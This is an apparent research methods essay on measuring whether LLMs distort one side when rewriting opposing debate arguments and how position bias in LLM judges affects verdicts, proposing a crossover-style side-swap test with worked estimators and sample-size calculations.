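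Llama-3.3-70B reversed mild supporters about 14 times as often as mild opponents, while Llama-4-Maverick mostly reversed strong opponents. Each prompt contained only one argument, so the order of the sides cannot explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues tried four remedies with GPT-4o-mini: giving worked examples, shuffling the list of stances, having the model name the stance before choosing its letter, and having it check its own work. None changed the preservation rate by more than 0.02. Telling GPT-5.4 to review its work as an impartial third party raised its rate from 0.593 to 0.637, and adding medium reasoning effort raised it to 0.775. But the review alone also increased reversals of "agree" from 7.6 to 25.2 per cent, while the review with reasoning cut them to 1.0 per cent.

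Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", and their labels showed that the model made errors both in writing arguments and in labelling them. When told to agree with the proposition, GPT-5.4 wrote 20 arguments, and most readers took each one as disagreement. One of them begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." When told to disagree, it wrote 20 arguments that people read as ordinary disagreement, but it then labelled all 20 as strong disagreement.

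A rewriter works from the original argument, so it should stray from the argument's position less often than a model given only a stance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which arguments are at risk than about how often a rewriter would stray.

### Why one side may suffer more

Liu and colleagues read some of the arguments and noticed three features that often accompanied drift. Models sometimes mishandled negation, especially when arguing against a proposition that was itself negative. The models also sometimes treated cautious support, which concedes points to the other side, as opposition. Propositions with words such as "ban" often came with reversals or wrong labels. These are impressions, and the study did not test whether these features caused drift.

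Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters how far they agreed with 239 policy statements and with reversed versions of them, made by adding "not" or by using an opposite such as "unable" for "able". A model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its reversal. Among the pairs where a model took a clear position on both versions, the share that broke this rule reached 14 per cent for the most consistent model and 27 per cent for the least. Rewordings that kept the meaning, such as changing active to passive, generally caused fewer errors. The models gave their own opinions on single sentences, so the study shows only that small models handle negation unreliably, not that they drop it when rewriting.

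An invented debate on the motion "The city should ban wood stoves" combines several of these risks. The opposing side writes:

> We should not ban wood stoves, at least not yet. Their smoke harms people with asthma, but the city hasn't shown that stoves, rather than traffic, cause most of the winter smog. About 900 homes have no other heating. Stoves sold since 2022 give off far less smoke than older ones. A ban would not stop people from burning wood outdoors. Replacing the oldest stoves might work nearly as well.

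A faithful rewrite might be:

> The city should not ban wood stoves yet. Their smoke harms people with asthma, but the city has not shown that most winter smog comes from stoves rather than traffic. About 900 homes have no other heating, and stoves sold since 2022 produce far less smoke than older ones. A ban would not stop outdoor wood burning. Replacing the oldest stoves might work nearly as well.

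And one that has drifted:

> Smoke from wood stoves harms people with asthma and adds to winter smog. Some homes have no other heating, and newer stoves give off far less smoke. A ban might not stop outdoor burning entirely. The city should therefore replace the oldest stoves first and phase in a ban later.

The drifted version supports the motion, though it sounds moderate. It turns "at least not yet" into a plan for a later ban, and a complaint about missing evidence into a statement that stoves add to the smog. The proposing side runs less risk of this kind of error because it can state its case in positive sentences ("smoke harms people, so ban the stoves").

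When a pipeline always puts the proposing side first, as formal debates usually do, the opposing side is always second and is also always the side with the negations. If its rewrites are worse, the cause could be its position or its wording. More debates in the same order would only measure the combined effect more precisely, so separating the two requires a side-swap test.

### Which outcomes to measure

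Five outcomes cover the damage seen in these studies. The original argument about stoves makes seven claims: a conclusion, a concession about asthma and five premises. The two rewrites score as follows, with the strict rule again requiring a claim to keep its figures and degree of confidence:

| Outcome | Definition | Faithful rewrite | Drifted rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | Recall | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 (3 of 7 if figures may be missing) |
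| Premises kept | Recall for premises only | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (2 of 5 if figures may be missing) |
| Claims added | Claims that the original does not support | 0 | 2 |
| Strength of commitment | Stance on the five-point scale (original: disagree) | Disagree | Agree |
| Length ratio | Words in the rewrite ÷ words in the original | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Length ratio is the only one of these measures that a program can score without error, but it is the least informative, because a rewrite can keep the argument's length and reverse its conclusion.

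The first step with claims is to list them, and models seem to do this well. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the main argument and supporting arguments from essays. One author checked the results for 30 human-written essays and found that all 134 extracted supporting arguments appeared in the essays and no important ones were missing.

The second step, deciding whether two claims match, is harder. Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which corrects for chance:

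kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the same study, two people compared 100 pairs of main arguments. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 when they rated overlap on a four-level scale and 0.80 when they only decided whether it was substantial. The yes-or-no question is therefore more reliable, but it can miss a dropped number or "not", because the rewritten claim may still overlap substantially with the original.

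Agreement was much lower when raters had to judge whether a rewrite kept its meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 282 rewritten claims and accepted 81.8 per cent as consistent with the originals, but kappa was only 0.25. Kappa was low partly because two raters who each accept about 82 per cent of claims would agree 70 per cent of the time by chance (0.82² + 0.18²), so a kappa of 0.25 still means they agreed on about 78 per cent. But they largely disagreed about which claims had changed, and a comparison between two sides depends on identifying those claims. Raters would probably agree more if they were asked separately whether the figure, the negation and the degree of confidence survived, instead of being asked one question about meaning.

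Premises also need to be matched by content. Counting premise sentences, as *CLEAR* does, would penalise even the faithful rewrite, which joins two premises in one sentence. To find added claims, a scorer can list the claims in the rewrite and look for each one in the original.

Strength of commitment is the hardest to score automatically. When Kim and colleagues used a similar five-point scale on 20 essays, a model's labels agreed with a human's 70 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.625). In the study of arguments about abandoning AI, individual human labels matched the human majority 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4's matched it 47 per cent of the time. A model that labels every moderate argument as strong can't detect a rewrite that turns moderate disagreement into strong, so people should score at least a sample.

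The order of the answer options matters too. When Liu and colleagues reversed the list of stances for GPT-4o-mini, the average preservation rate barely changed (0.570 to 0.584). But the rate for "agree strongly" fell from 0.933 to 0.830 when it moved from first to last, and the rate for "disagree strongly" rose from 0.784 to 0.907 when it moved from last to first. An experimenter who always listed the options in one order could mistake this position effect for a difference between the two sides.

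## Judges shown two texts: what changes when the sides trade places

The order of the answer options can change how a model labels a single text. When a model compares two texts, the order of the texts can also change its verdict. Researchers measure this second effect by showing the model the same pair twice, with the texts swapped the second time.

Later studies of model judges still build on a version of this test from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two similar answers, and asked three judge models which was better. Then they swapped the answers and asked again. The percentages were:

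| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the two answers apart. Rewriting both sides of a debate with one model makes judging it somewhat more like this test, because it removes differences in style that might otherwise sway the judge. But the sides still defend opposite answers, so the judge has more to go on than it would with two versions of one reply.

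Part of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, the model favoured the first answer in only 11.2 per cent of cases and the second in 28.7 per cent. The labels "Side A" and "Side B" could have the same effect in a debate, so an experimenter who swaps the texts should also vary which label comes first.

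Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The cautious one counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise declares a tie. The other judges each pair once, in random order, and relies on large numbers to balance the positions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0 to 77.5 per cent, but the researchers warned that a consistent judge may not be accurate.

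### Changed verdicts behind a small average

In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues showed twelve judge models, released in 2024 and 2025, 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. The pairs covered seven languages, and the judges compared them on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, with ties allowed. On average, the judges chose the response shown first both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and the one shown second both times in 4.2 per cent. Their verdict stayed the same after the swap in 64.8 per cent. In the remaining 16 per cent, they preferred a response in one order and declared a tie in the other.

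Mikhailov and colleagues also gave each judge a position score. A verdict for the first response counts as +1, a verdict for the second as −1 and a tie as 0, and the score is the average over both orders. The average score was +0.14. The bias towards the first response was strongest in English, Spanish and Norwegian, at about +0.2, and weakest in French, Hindi and Yoruba, at less than +0.1. Individual judges differed widely:

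| Judge | Position score | First place won both times (%) | Second place won both times (%) | Verdict kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.19 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 86.8 |

Qwen3-32B had almost no position bias on average, yet it changed nearly a third of its verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B had a strong bias but changed slightly fewer. The position score misses these changes because opposite errors cancel. If f is the share of pairs in which the first place wins both times, s is the share in which the second place does, and the judge never declares a tie, then:

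average bias = f − s

share of verdicts that change = f + s

If a judge picks whichever text is shown first in 15 per cent of debates (f) and whichever is shown second in another 15 per cent (s), it has no average position bias. But swapping the texts changes its verdict in 30 per cent of debates, so the display order decides who wins them.

A model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run, so not every changed verdict is due to order. Mikhailov and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so their figures include this noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the majority for their task. The median was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but the least stable task reached 56 per cent. The order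 of the answers varied at random between repeats, so these figures also combine noise with order effects.

Yagubyan reports that the first answer won the majority of votes on 72 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 59 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini, and that only the higher figure is statistically significant. Both figures are hard to interpret because "first" could mean two things. If it means whichever answer the judge read first, a judge that preferred one of the answers would have split its votes between the two positions as the order changed. The votes were usually near unanimous, so the judges would have had to pick the same position almost every time, regardless of which answer was there. If "first" means one fixed answer, a majority for it shows a preference for that text, not its position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that verdicts are unstable than that judges favour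 the first text.

The judges also chose winners when they had little reason to prefer either answer. When the same models scored each answer by itself, the two answers were on average only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale.

### Debates shown in both orders

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. Each model judge read every debate twice, once with the debaters in their original order and once with them reversed. Because model judges preferred longer arguments, Khan and colleagues also asked the debaters for 100 words and rejected anything under 70 or over 150.

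GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of the judges, and people judging debates had very little. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50 per cent confident whenever swapping the sides reversed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in those cases, but in a quarter of them it was still over 98 per cent. An experimenter therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify order-dependent verdicts, and has to run both orders.

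Averaging the verdicts from both display orders keeps position from helping either side overall. But when the judge changes its pick after the swap, each side gets half a win. That score doesn't show who argued better, so the debate provides no useful signal for training debaters.

### 369 judges and four detective stories

In the Brown University study of rhetorical manipulation, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges never read the story and earned a bonus for choosing the right side. Each debate had six speeches, two each for the facts, the accusations and the rebuttals.

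The 68 debates came from four stories. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, in which one side used one of four techniques: padding, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to facts it had already stated. The researchers applied every technique to each side of every story.

Side A always spoke first. Judges chose Side A 66.9 per cent of the time when it used manipulation and 49.7 per cent when Side B did. The average shift towards the side using manipulation was half that difference, or 8.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, though none was statistically significant on its own.

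Each story appears equally often in both conditions, so differences in story difficulty cannot produce this shift. The shift may be smaller with ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

The effect of speaking order is larger, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that nothing else explains the gap, because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But they never reversed the order within a story, so any difference between the two pairs of stories would look like an effect of order.

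The stories did differ. The accuracy figures below come from the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The next column uses votes from people who read the full stories on the website that published them. It gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for either the culprit or the innocent suspect. The last column shows how many of the six model judges chose correctly in the plain debate.

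| Story | True side speaks | Judges correct (%) | Readers choosing the culprit (%) | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72 | 84 | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66 | 53 | 2 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29 | 58 | 3 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51 | 86 | 5 of 6 |

The study has many judges, but it compares speaking orders using only four stories, two for each order. If order had no effect and chance alone decided which two stories put the true side first, those two would still have the highest accuracy one time in six. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but they treat the judges as independent when calculating it and don't account for the four stories.

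The readers' votes and the models' verdicts make a real order effect more plausible. If the stories in which the true side spoke second were harder, readers and models should have done worse on them, but neither did. Both checks are imperfect, however, because readers had the whole story, while the human judges had only the debate, which one side may have argued better. The models read the debates in the same fixed order as the human judges, so if the models favored the second speaker, that could have hidden a difference in difficulty.

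The written explanations suggest another cause. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for everyone else. Of these 56 explanations, 53 came from the two stories in which the true side spoke first. In the story about the necklace, for example, the culprit's high heels had left marks in the carpet. Judges who cited physical evidence there were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who didn't. These two stories may just have given the true side better clues, or hearing the true side first may have helped judges notice the clues.

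Judges also chose the manipulated side 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second, but this gap is not separate evidence of an order effect. Although the manipulation was balanced across stories, Side A accused the same suspect in every version of a story. The same gap would appear if Side A had the stronger case in some stories for reasons unrelated to order.

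Other debate experiments don't settle which position has the advantage. Khan and colleagues found little position bias in people, and Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sequential debate can favour the second speaker. Reversing the speeches within each stage at Brown would have tested this directly. Debaters were prompted not to answer each other in their accusations, and the rebuttals replied to those accusations, so most of the speeches could probably have been swapped and still made sense.

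### Comparing two rewrites with a model judge

If an experimenter asks a model which of two rewrites is better, the model's position bias affects the result. With a position score of +0.14, the average in *PRIMEAPE*, two equally good rewrites would appear to differ by 14 percentage points in favour of the one shown first. If ties count as half a win for each, the first would win 57% to 43%.

A judge's bias toward the text it sees first can look like a position effect in rewriting. Suppose the model rewrites the Lake Tessel arguments in both orders and treats the two sides equally, and the experimenter always shows the judge the rewrites in the order the model wrote them. Side A wins 57 to 43 when its rewrite comes first, and Side B wins 57 to 43 when the order is reversed. A position effect in the rewriting would produce the same pattern.

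Showing every pair in both display orders removes the false advantage a text gets from its place, but it doesn't restore the information lost when the judge picks a place regardless of the text. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judge did this in 19.2 per cent of comparisons (15.0 + 4.2). If a judge preferred Side A's rewrite by 20 points in the other comparisons, the overall difference would be about 16 points, so a small position effect would be harder to detect.

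Order is more complicated to control when a judge compares the fidelity of two rewrites, because the judge also needs both originals. Four texts can be shown in 24 orders, and swapping only the rewrites leaves the originals in the same order. Scoring each rewrite separately against its own original avoids the comparison between sides.

### When rewriting order and display order coincide

Display position also matters in the debate itself, after the rewriter has finished. Suppose that coming first in the rewriting prompt gives a side a better rewrite, and that this raises its chance of winning by 4 points above an even contest. Suppose also that being shown first raises it by 7 points, which is what a position score of +0.14 implies. If the two advantages simply add, Side A's chances of winning an otherwise even debate are:

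| | Side A shown first | Side B shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Side A rewritten first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Side B rewritten first | 0.53 | 0.39 |

A pipeline that passes the rewrites to the judge in the order it wrote them uses only the top left and bottom right cells. The side that goes first then gains 11 points, and nobody can tell from the verdicts how much came from being rewritten first and how much from being shown first. If the pipeline also always puts the proposing side first, that side gets both advantages in every debate.

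Reversing the display order every time would use only the other two cells. Side A would win 47 per cent of the time when the model rewrote it first and 53 per cent when the model rewrote it second. An experimenter could easily conclude that the second rewrite is slightly better, when in fact the first is better.

Drawing the display order at random for each debate makes all four combinations of rewriting order and display order equally common. Side A then wins 54 per cent of the time when it is rewritten first and 46 per cent when it is rewritten second, which isolates the 4-point advantage of being rewritten first. The same side still gets both the rewriting and display advantages in about half of the debates, but only by chance.

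Differences in rewriting could affect the verdict by making one side longer. Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often model judges and people chose the longer response as better overall. When the lengths differed by less than 25 per cent, the models chose it about as often as people did (0.2 points less). When one response was at least twice as long, the models chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer responses may also have had different content, so length may not be the only cause. In the Lake Tessel example, Side A's rewrite is 40 per cent longer than Side B's, so it falls between these two cases.

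The advantages may not add as they do in the table. A rewriter that makes the two arguments very similar could leave the judge more dependent on display order, as with the near-identical answers from MT-Bench. A rewriter that badly damages one argument could make display order matter less, since the other side would win in either position. If the effects add, the top left cell must equal 0.47 + 0.53 − 0.39 = 0.61. Any clear departure from that value means that the effect of display order depends on which side the model rewrote first.

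## A side-swap test for a two-sided rewriter

A verdict is an indirect measure of a rewriter, because the judge has its own position bias and a side can still win after the rewrite drops several of its claims. A direct test would have the model rewrite the two sides in both orders and compare each rewrite with its original. No published experiment appears to have done this with opposing arguments, but an experimenter can build the test from methods used in medical trials, audits of model judges and the video experiment by Xu and colleagues.

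*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) describes a debate system that comes close to this test. Copies of GPT-4o debated whether a news item was real or fake, then one judge wrote a neutral synopsis of the debate and five others scored the sides. Reversing the speaking order changed the verdict on 12 of 200 items, and replacing the labels "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed it on 9. But the study measured the judges' scores and did not compare the synopsis with the speeches, so it could have missed a synopsis that was unfair to whoever spoke second. Reversing the speakers presumably also meant generating a new debate, so some of the 12 changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

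### Two orders, as in a crossover trial

In a crossover trial, every patient takes both treatments and so serves as their own control (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019, *CONSORT 2010 statement*). The researchers choose the order at random because the time of treatment can also have an effect. In an example from the textbook chapter *Chapter 12 Crossover trials*, if everyone took headache drug A and then drug B, a difference between the drugs might be due to a change in the weather.

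Penn State's *15.8*, a lesson on analysing such trials, uses data from 13 children with asthma who took two drugs, formoterol and salbutamol. The outcome was how fast they could breathe out, in litres per minute:

| Order | Children | Average advantage of formoterol |
|---|---|---|
| Formoterol first | 7 | 30.7 |
| Salbutamol first | 6 | 62.5 |

The estimated difference between the drugs is 46.6, the average of the two rows. The period effect is 15.9, half the gap between the rows. Readings were higher in the second period, which helped whichever drug came second. In a side-swap test, sides replace drugs and positions replace periods. The main result is then the position effect, the counterpart of the period effect that was a nuisance in the trial.

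Each patient in a drug trial can take the drugs in only one order, because the patient's body changes and one drug may still be working when the next one starts. Trials therefore leave a gap, called a washout, between treatments. A model keeps nothing between separate calls, so an experimenter can run the same debate in both orders, starting fresh each time.

Within a call, however, the first rewrite stays in the context while the model writes the second, as an earlier drug might stay in the blood. If each side's rewrite affects the other's equally, this carry-over is part of the position effect. If one side's rewrite has more influence, an experimenter who runs only the two orders can't distinguish that from a position effect that is larger for one side. Dwan and colleagues describe the same limit in drug trials. They also warn against the once-common practice of testing for carry-over and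 discarding the second period's data if the test was positive. Choosing the analysis after looking at the data gave biased answers, so an experimenter should fix the analysis before the first run.

### The estimators

The letters A and B already suggest an order, so let P be the proposing side and C the opposing (con) side. "P first" is the fidelity of P's rewrite when P is in first place, and the other terms follow the same pattern:

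position effect = ½ × [(P first − P second) + (C first − C second)]

side effect = ½ × [(P first + P second) − (C first + C second)]

SAS's *The TTEST Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, uses half-differences of the same kind for period and treatment effects.

In the invented recall scores for Lake Tessel, Side A (here P) scored 0.90 when placed first and 0.80 when placed second, and Side B (here C) scored 0.80 and 0.70. The position effect is ½ × [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.70)] = 0.10, and the side effect is ½ × [(0.90 + 0.80) − (0.80 + 0.70)] = 0.10, in favour of P. With P first, the two effects add up to a gap of 0.20, and with C first they cancel, so an audit that tests only one order can find bias or fairness just because of the order it used.

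Four scores also allow a third comparison, between the total fidelity of the two orders:

order effect = ½ × [(P first + C second) − (C first + P second)]

Here it is zero, since the scores add up to 1.60 in both orders. But suppose each side makes ten claims, and the model keeps nine per side when P comes first and eight per side when C does. The position and side effects are then both zero, but the model keeps two more claims in total when P comes first. This could happen if P's rewrite is a better example to follow when rewriting C than C's rewrite is when rewriting P.

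Two orders are enough for two sides, but a debate between four answers has 24 possible orders. Rotating the list (1234, 2341, 3412, 4123) puts each answer in each place once, but answer 2 directly follows answer 1 in three of the four orders. In a Williams square, such as 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132, each answer still appears in each place once, and it also directly follows each other answer once. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) shows that using such squares instead of random orders can make it easier to identify the best of several close items, at no extra cost.

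A video's neighbours can matter in practice. Xu and colleagues rotated their groups of four videos, then ran all 24 orders with one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Coverage of the middle videos averaged 1.10 points below that of the outer ones with rotation, but only 0.41 points below with all 24 orders.

### Separating reading from writing

In the usual format, the side that the model reads first is also the side it rewrites first. Crossing the two orders gives four cells. The model reads P or C first, and in each case it writes P or C first. These invented recall scores are averages over both sides:

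| | Rewritten first | Rewritten second |
|---|---|---|
| Read first | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Read second | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The reading effect is the difference between the rows, averaged over the columns. A side does 0.06 worse when it is read first. The writing effect is the difference between the columns, and a side does 0.06 better when it is rewritten first. The usual format compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so the two effects cancel and the side-swap test shows no position effect. If a developer changed the prompt so that the model wrote the sides in reverse order, a gap of 0.12 would appear.

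The distance between an original and its rewrite, measured as the number of texts in between, could produce this pattern. In the usual format, that number is always one. When the writing order is reversed, it is zero for the side read second and two for the side read first. If each intervening text lowers the score by 0.06, the scores would match the table above. Reading and writing effects of equal size and opposite sign are therefore a reason to suspect distance, although four cells can't prove it.

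The four-cell design doesn't show why writing order matters. A later rewrite may be worse because the earlier one is a bad example, or only because the context has grown. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines carry-over as the difference between outcomes under two sequences that differ only in an earlier treatment. To apply this definition, an experimenter can replace P's finished rewrite with another version, such as a much terser one, and then have the model write C's. Xie and Alanwar edited earlier grades in a similar way.

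Another option is to show the model both originals but ask for only one rewrite per call, so no earlier rewrite is in the context. Xu and colleagues tried this with video summaries, using the model InternVL3.5-14B. Asking for one summary at a time raised average coverage in all six settings, by 0.1 to 4.5 points, when the input held four videos, but lowered it in all six, by 0.7 to 5.6 points, when the input held two. So with two texts, writing both rewrites in one response isn't necessarily worse.

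### The company effect

All four cells put both arguments in the same prompt, so measuring the company effect requires another condition in which the model rewrites each side alone.

In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), four models corrected the grammar of between 1 and 120 sentences per prompt. As the number grew, they left a larger share of sentences unchanged and made six or more edits to a smaller share. If rewriting two arguments together also makes a model edit less, each rewrite might keep more of the original's claims but also more of its taunts. Higher fidelity in the shared prompt could then mean that the model rewrote less than it was asked to, so an experimenter should also check how similar the two rewrites are in length and tone.

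A solo prompt leaves out the opponent's text, but it is also shorter than a shared prompt and asks for one rewrite instead of two. Pairing each argument with an unrelated argument of similar length would show how much these other differences matter. If P keeps 92 per cent of its claims alone, 91 per cent beside an argument about school uniforms and 85 per cent beside C, most of the loss comes from the opposition between the texts.

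### Labels, instructions and scoring

The prompt must refer to each argument, but ordinal labels become ambiguous when the model reads the arguments in one order and writes them in another. Xu and colleagues numbered their videos from zero, and models sometimes took "video 1" to mean the first video rather than the second. When the numbering started from one, the share of summaries in second position whose best match was the right video rose by 14 percentage points.

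Names without a natural order, such as "Birch" and "Maple", avoid this problem, but a model may still prefer one name, as Claude-v1 preferred "Assistant A". The experimenter can assign the names at random for each debate and keep them fixed across its runs. Running every debate with both assignments is more thorough. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes an experiment that crossed two question orders with two sets of labels in this way and gave the label sets equal weights, fixed in advance.

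The instructions should also stay in one place. When Xu and colleagues moved them from before the videos to after, the share of summaries with confirmed details from another video rose from 1.9 to 3.6 per cent. One model described a reindeer enjoying an ice cream cone, but the reindeer was drinking from a coffee cup and the ice cream came from another video. In a debate, a leaked detail may be a concession, like the phosphorus claim in Side B's rewrite, so a scorer should record whether each added claim comes from the opponent.

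A scorer who doesn't know which order produced a rewrite should score each one separately against its own original. For most of their videos, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 decide whether a summary covered each sentence of a human reference. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with the average of three human annotators' scores, which correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.78. This agreement is good enough for averages, but people should check a sample of the rewrites, especially for lost negations.

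### Repeated runs and identical texts

Fidelity would vary somewhat even in a fixed order, because models usually sample their output at random. The variation between repeated runs in the same order is the baseline for judging the effect of a swap.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on legal cases in which reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the model. This effect was nearly always larger than the inconsistency in the models' decisions on the same cases without arguments. But deciding a case without arguments is a different task, and its outcome may be more or less stable. A better baseline would repeat the run with the arguments in the same order.

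If a side's recall is roughly normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08, two runs of the same prompt will differ by 2 × 0.08 ÷ √π ≈ 0.09 on average. An average absolute change of 0.09 after a swap is therefore no evidence of an order effect.

A further control is to give the model the same argument twice, once under each label. Any consistent difference between the two rewrites must then come from position or from the labels. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues tested judge models with identical texts and called a preference between them dark current, after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. They report that two judges never preferred one copy over the other on 102 tasks, under either of two sets of instructions. But under the stricter instructions, one of these judges picked the better of two different answers only 59 per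 cent of the time.

Passing this control would be similarly weak evidence for a rewriter, and much less informative than failing it, because a model that notices the repetition may just copy its first rewrite.

### Analysing the results

The unit of analysis is the debate. Two orders, four cells or ten repeats of one debate give one independent observation, so the experimenter should average them into a single position effect per debate. Usami and colleagues likewise do not count repeated or reversed judge calls as independent. If several debates share a source, the source is the safer unit. The Brown University study by Liu and colleagues had 369 judges, but its evidence on speaking order came from four stories.

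A sign-flip test can then show whether the average position effect could be due to chance. If order makes no difference, the labels "P first" and "C first" on a debate's two runs could be swapped, which would reverse the sign of its position effect but not change its size. Suppose six debates have position effects of 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and −0.05, which add up to 0.40. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs, and 8 of them give a total of at least 0.40 or at most −0.40. The p-value is 8 ÷ 64 = 0.125, so these six debates are weak evidence of a position effect. With hundreds of debates, a computer would try a random sample of sign patterns instead of all of them.

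The test assumes that nothing else differs between the orders. If the experimenter ran every P-first prompt on Monday and every C-first prompt on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an order effect. Running the two orders in a random sequence prevents this. The result also applies only to the configuration tested, so a new version of the model needs a new test. Usami and colleagues define a configuration to include the model version, prompt template, sampling settings and serving software.

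If position effects favour the side placed first in some debates and the side placed second in others, they can cancel out in the mean, as they do for judges. An experimenter should therefore report both the mean change and the mean absolute change, with the absolute change between repeated runs as the baseline for the latter. Similarly, for judges comparing advertisements in chatbot answers, *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports both the share of verdicts that change after a swap and an estimate of each judge's average preference for one version.

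The results should also report overall fidelity, because a rewriter that drops half of each side's claims can still treat both sides equally. Xu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may show more position bias partly because they preserve more detail in the positions they favour. Tight length limits can also hide a bias. In one set of four-video inputs, coverage of the middle videos was 0.6 points below that of the outer ones when the summaries had two sentences each, 2.6 points below with four and 3.7 with six. The test should therefore use the same word limit that the rewriter will have in practice.

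Comparing the two sides' position effects requires more care. Li and Ding show that averaging over random orders can give the wrong answer about which of two groups of items is better, and that more runs don't correct it. One reason is that the same influence affects easy and borderline items differently. Suppose coming second lowers the odds of keeping any claim by 40 per cent. The chance of keeping a claim then falls from 95 to 92 per cent if the claim is easy, but from 60 to 47 per cent if it is borderline. A side with more borderline claims will therefore seem more sensitive to position. A regression on the odds, with a separate term for each claim, accounts for this. Li and Ding fit a regression of this type to judges' decisions.

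### Claiming that there is no effect

A test that finds no significant position effect may have been too small to detect one. Some effects in current models are slight, like the gap of about two points that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 in English. To claim that order doesn't matter, an experimenter needs an equivalence test, which starts by setting the largest acceptable effect.

Suppose that limit is 0.03 in either direction. The experimenter can claim equivalence at the usual 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the position effect lies between −0.03 and +0.03. With 196 debates and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15 ÷ √196 = 0.011, and the interval extends 0.018 either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.005 would pass, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.023. An estimate of 0.015 would be inconclusive, because its interval of −0.003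 to 0.033 includes both zero and effects above the limit.

Equivalence in English doesn't guarantee equivalence in other languages. Li and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was almost unaffected by position in English but noticeably affected in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

### How many debates

The number of debates depends on the smallest effect worth detecting (δ) and on the standard deviation of the position effect from debate to debate (σ). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent level:

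number of debates = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.15 takes 7.84 × 25 = 196 debates. If each side makes ten claims, an effect of this size means that coming first preserves about one extra claim in every three rewrites. Detecting half that effect would take four times as many debates, or 784. Showing equivalence within ±0.03 takes about 215 debates if the true effect is zero.

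The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured it for a two-sided rewriter. A pilot of 30 debates would estimate it with a standard error of about 13 per cent. The number of debates required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the pilot's estimate of that number could easily be wrong by a quarter.

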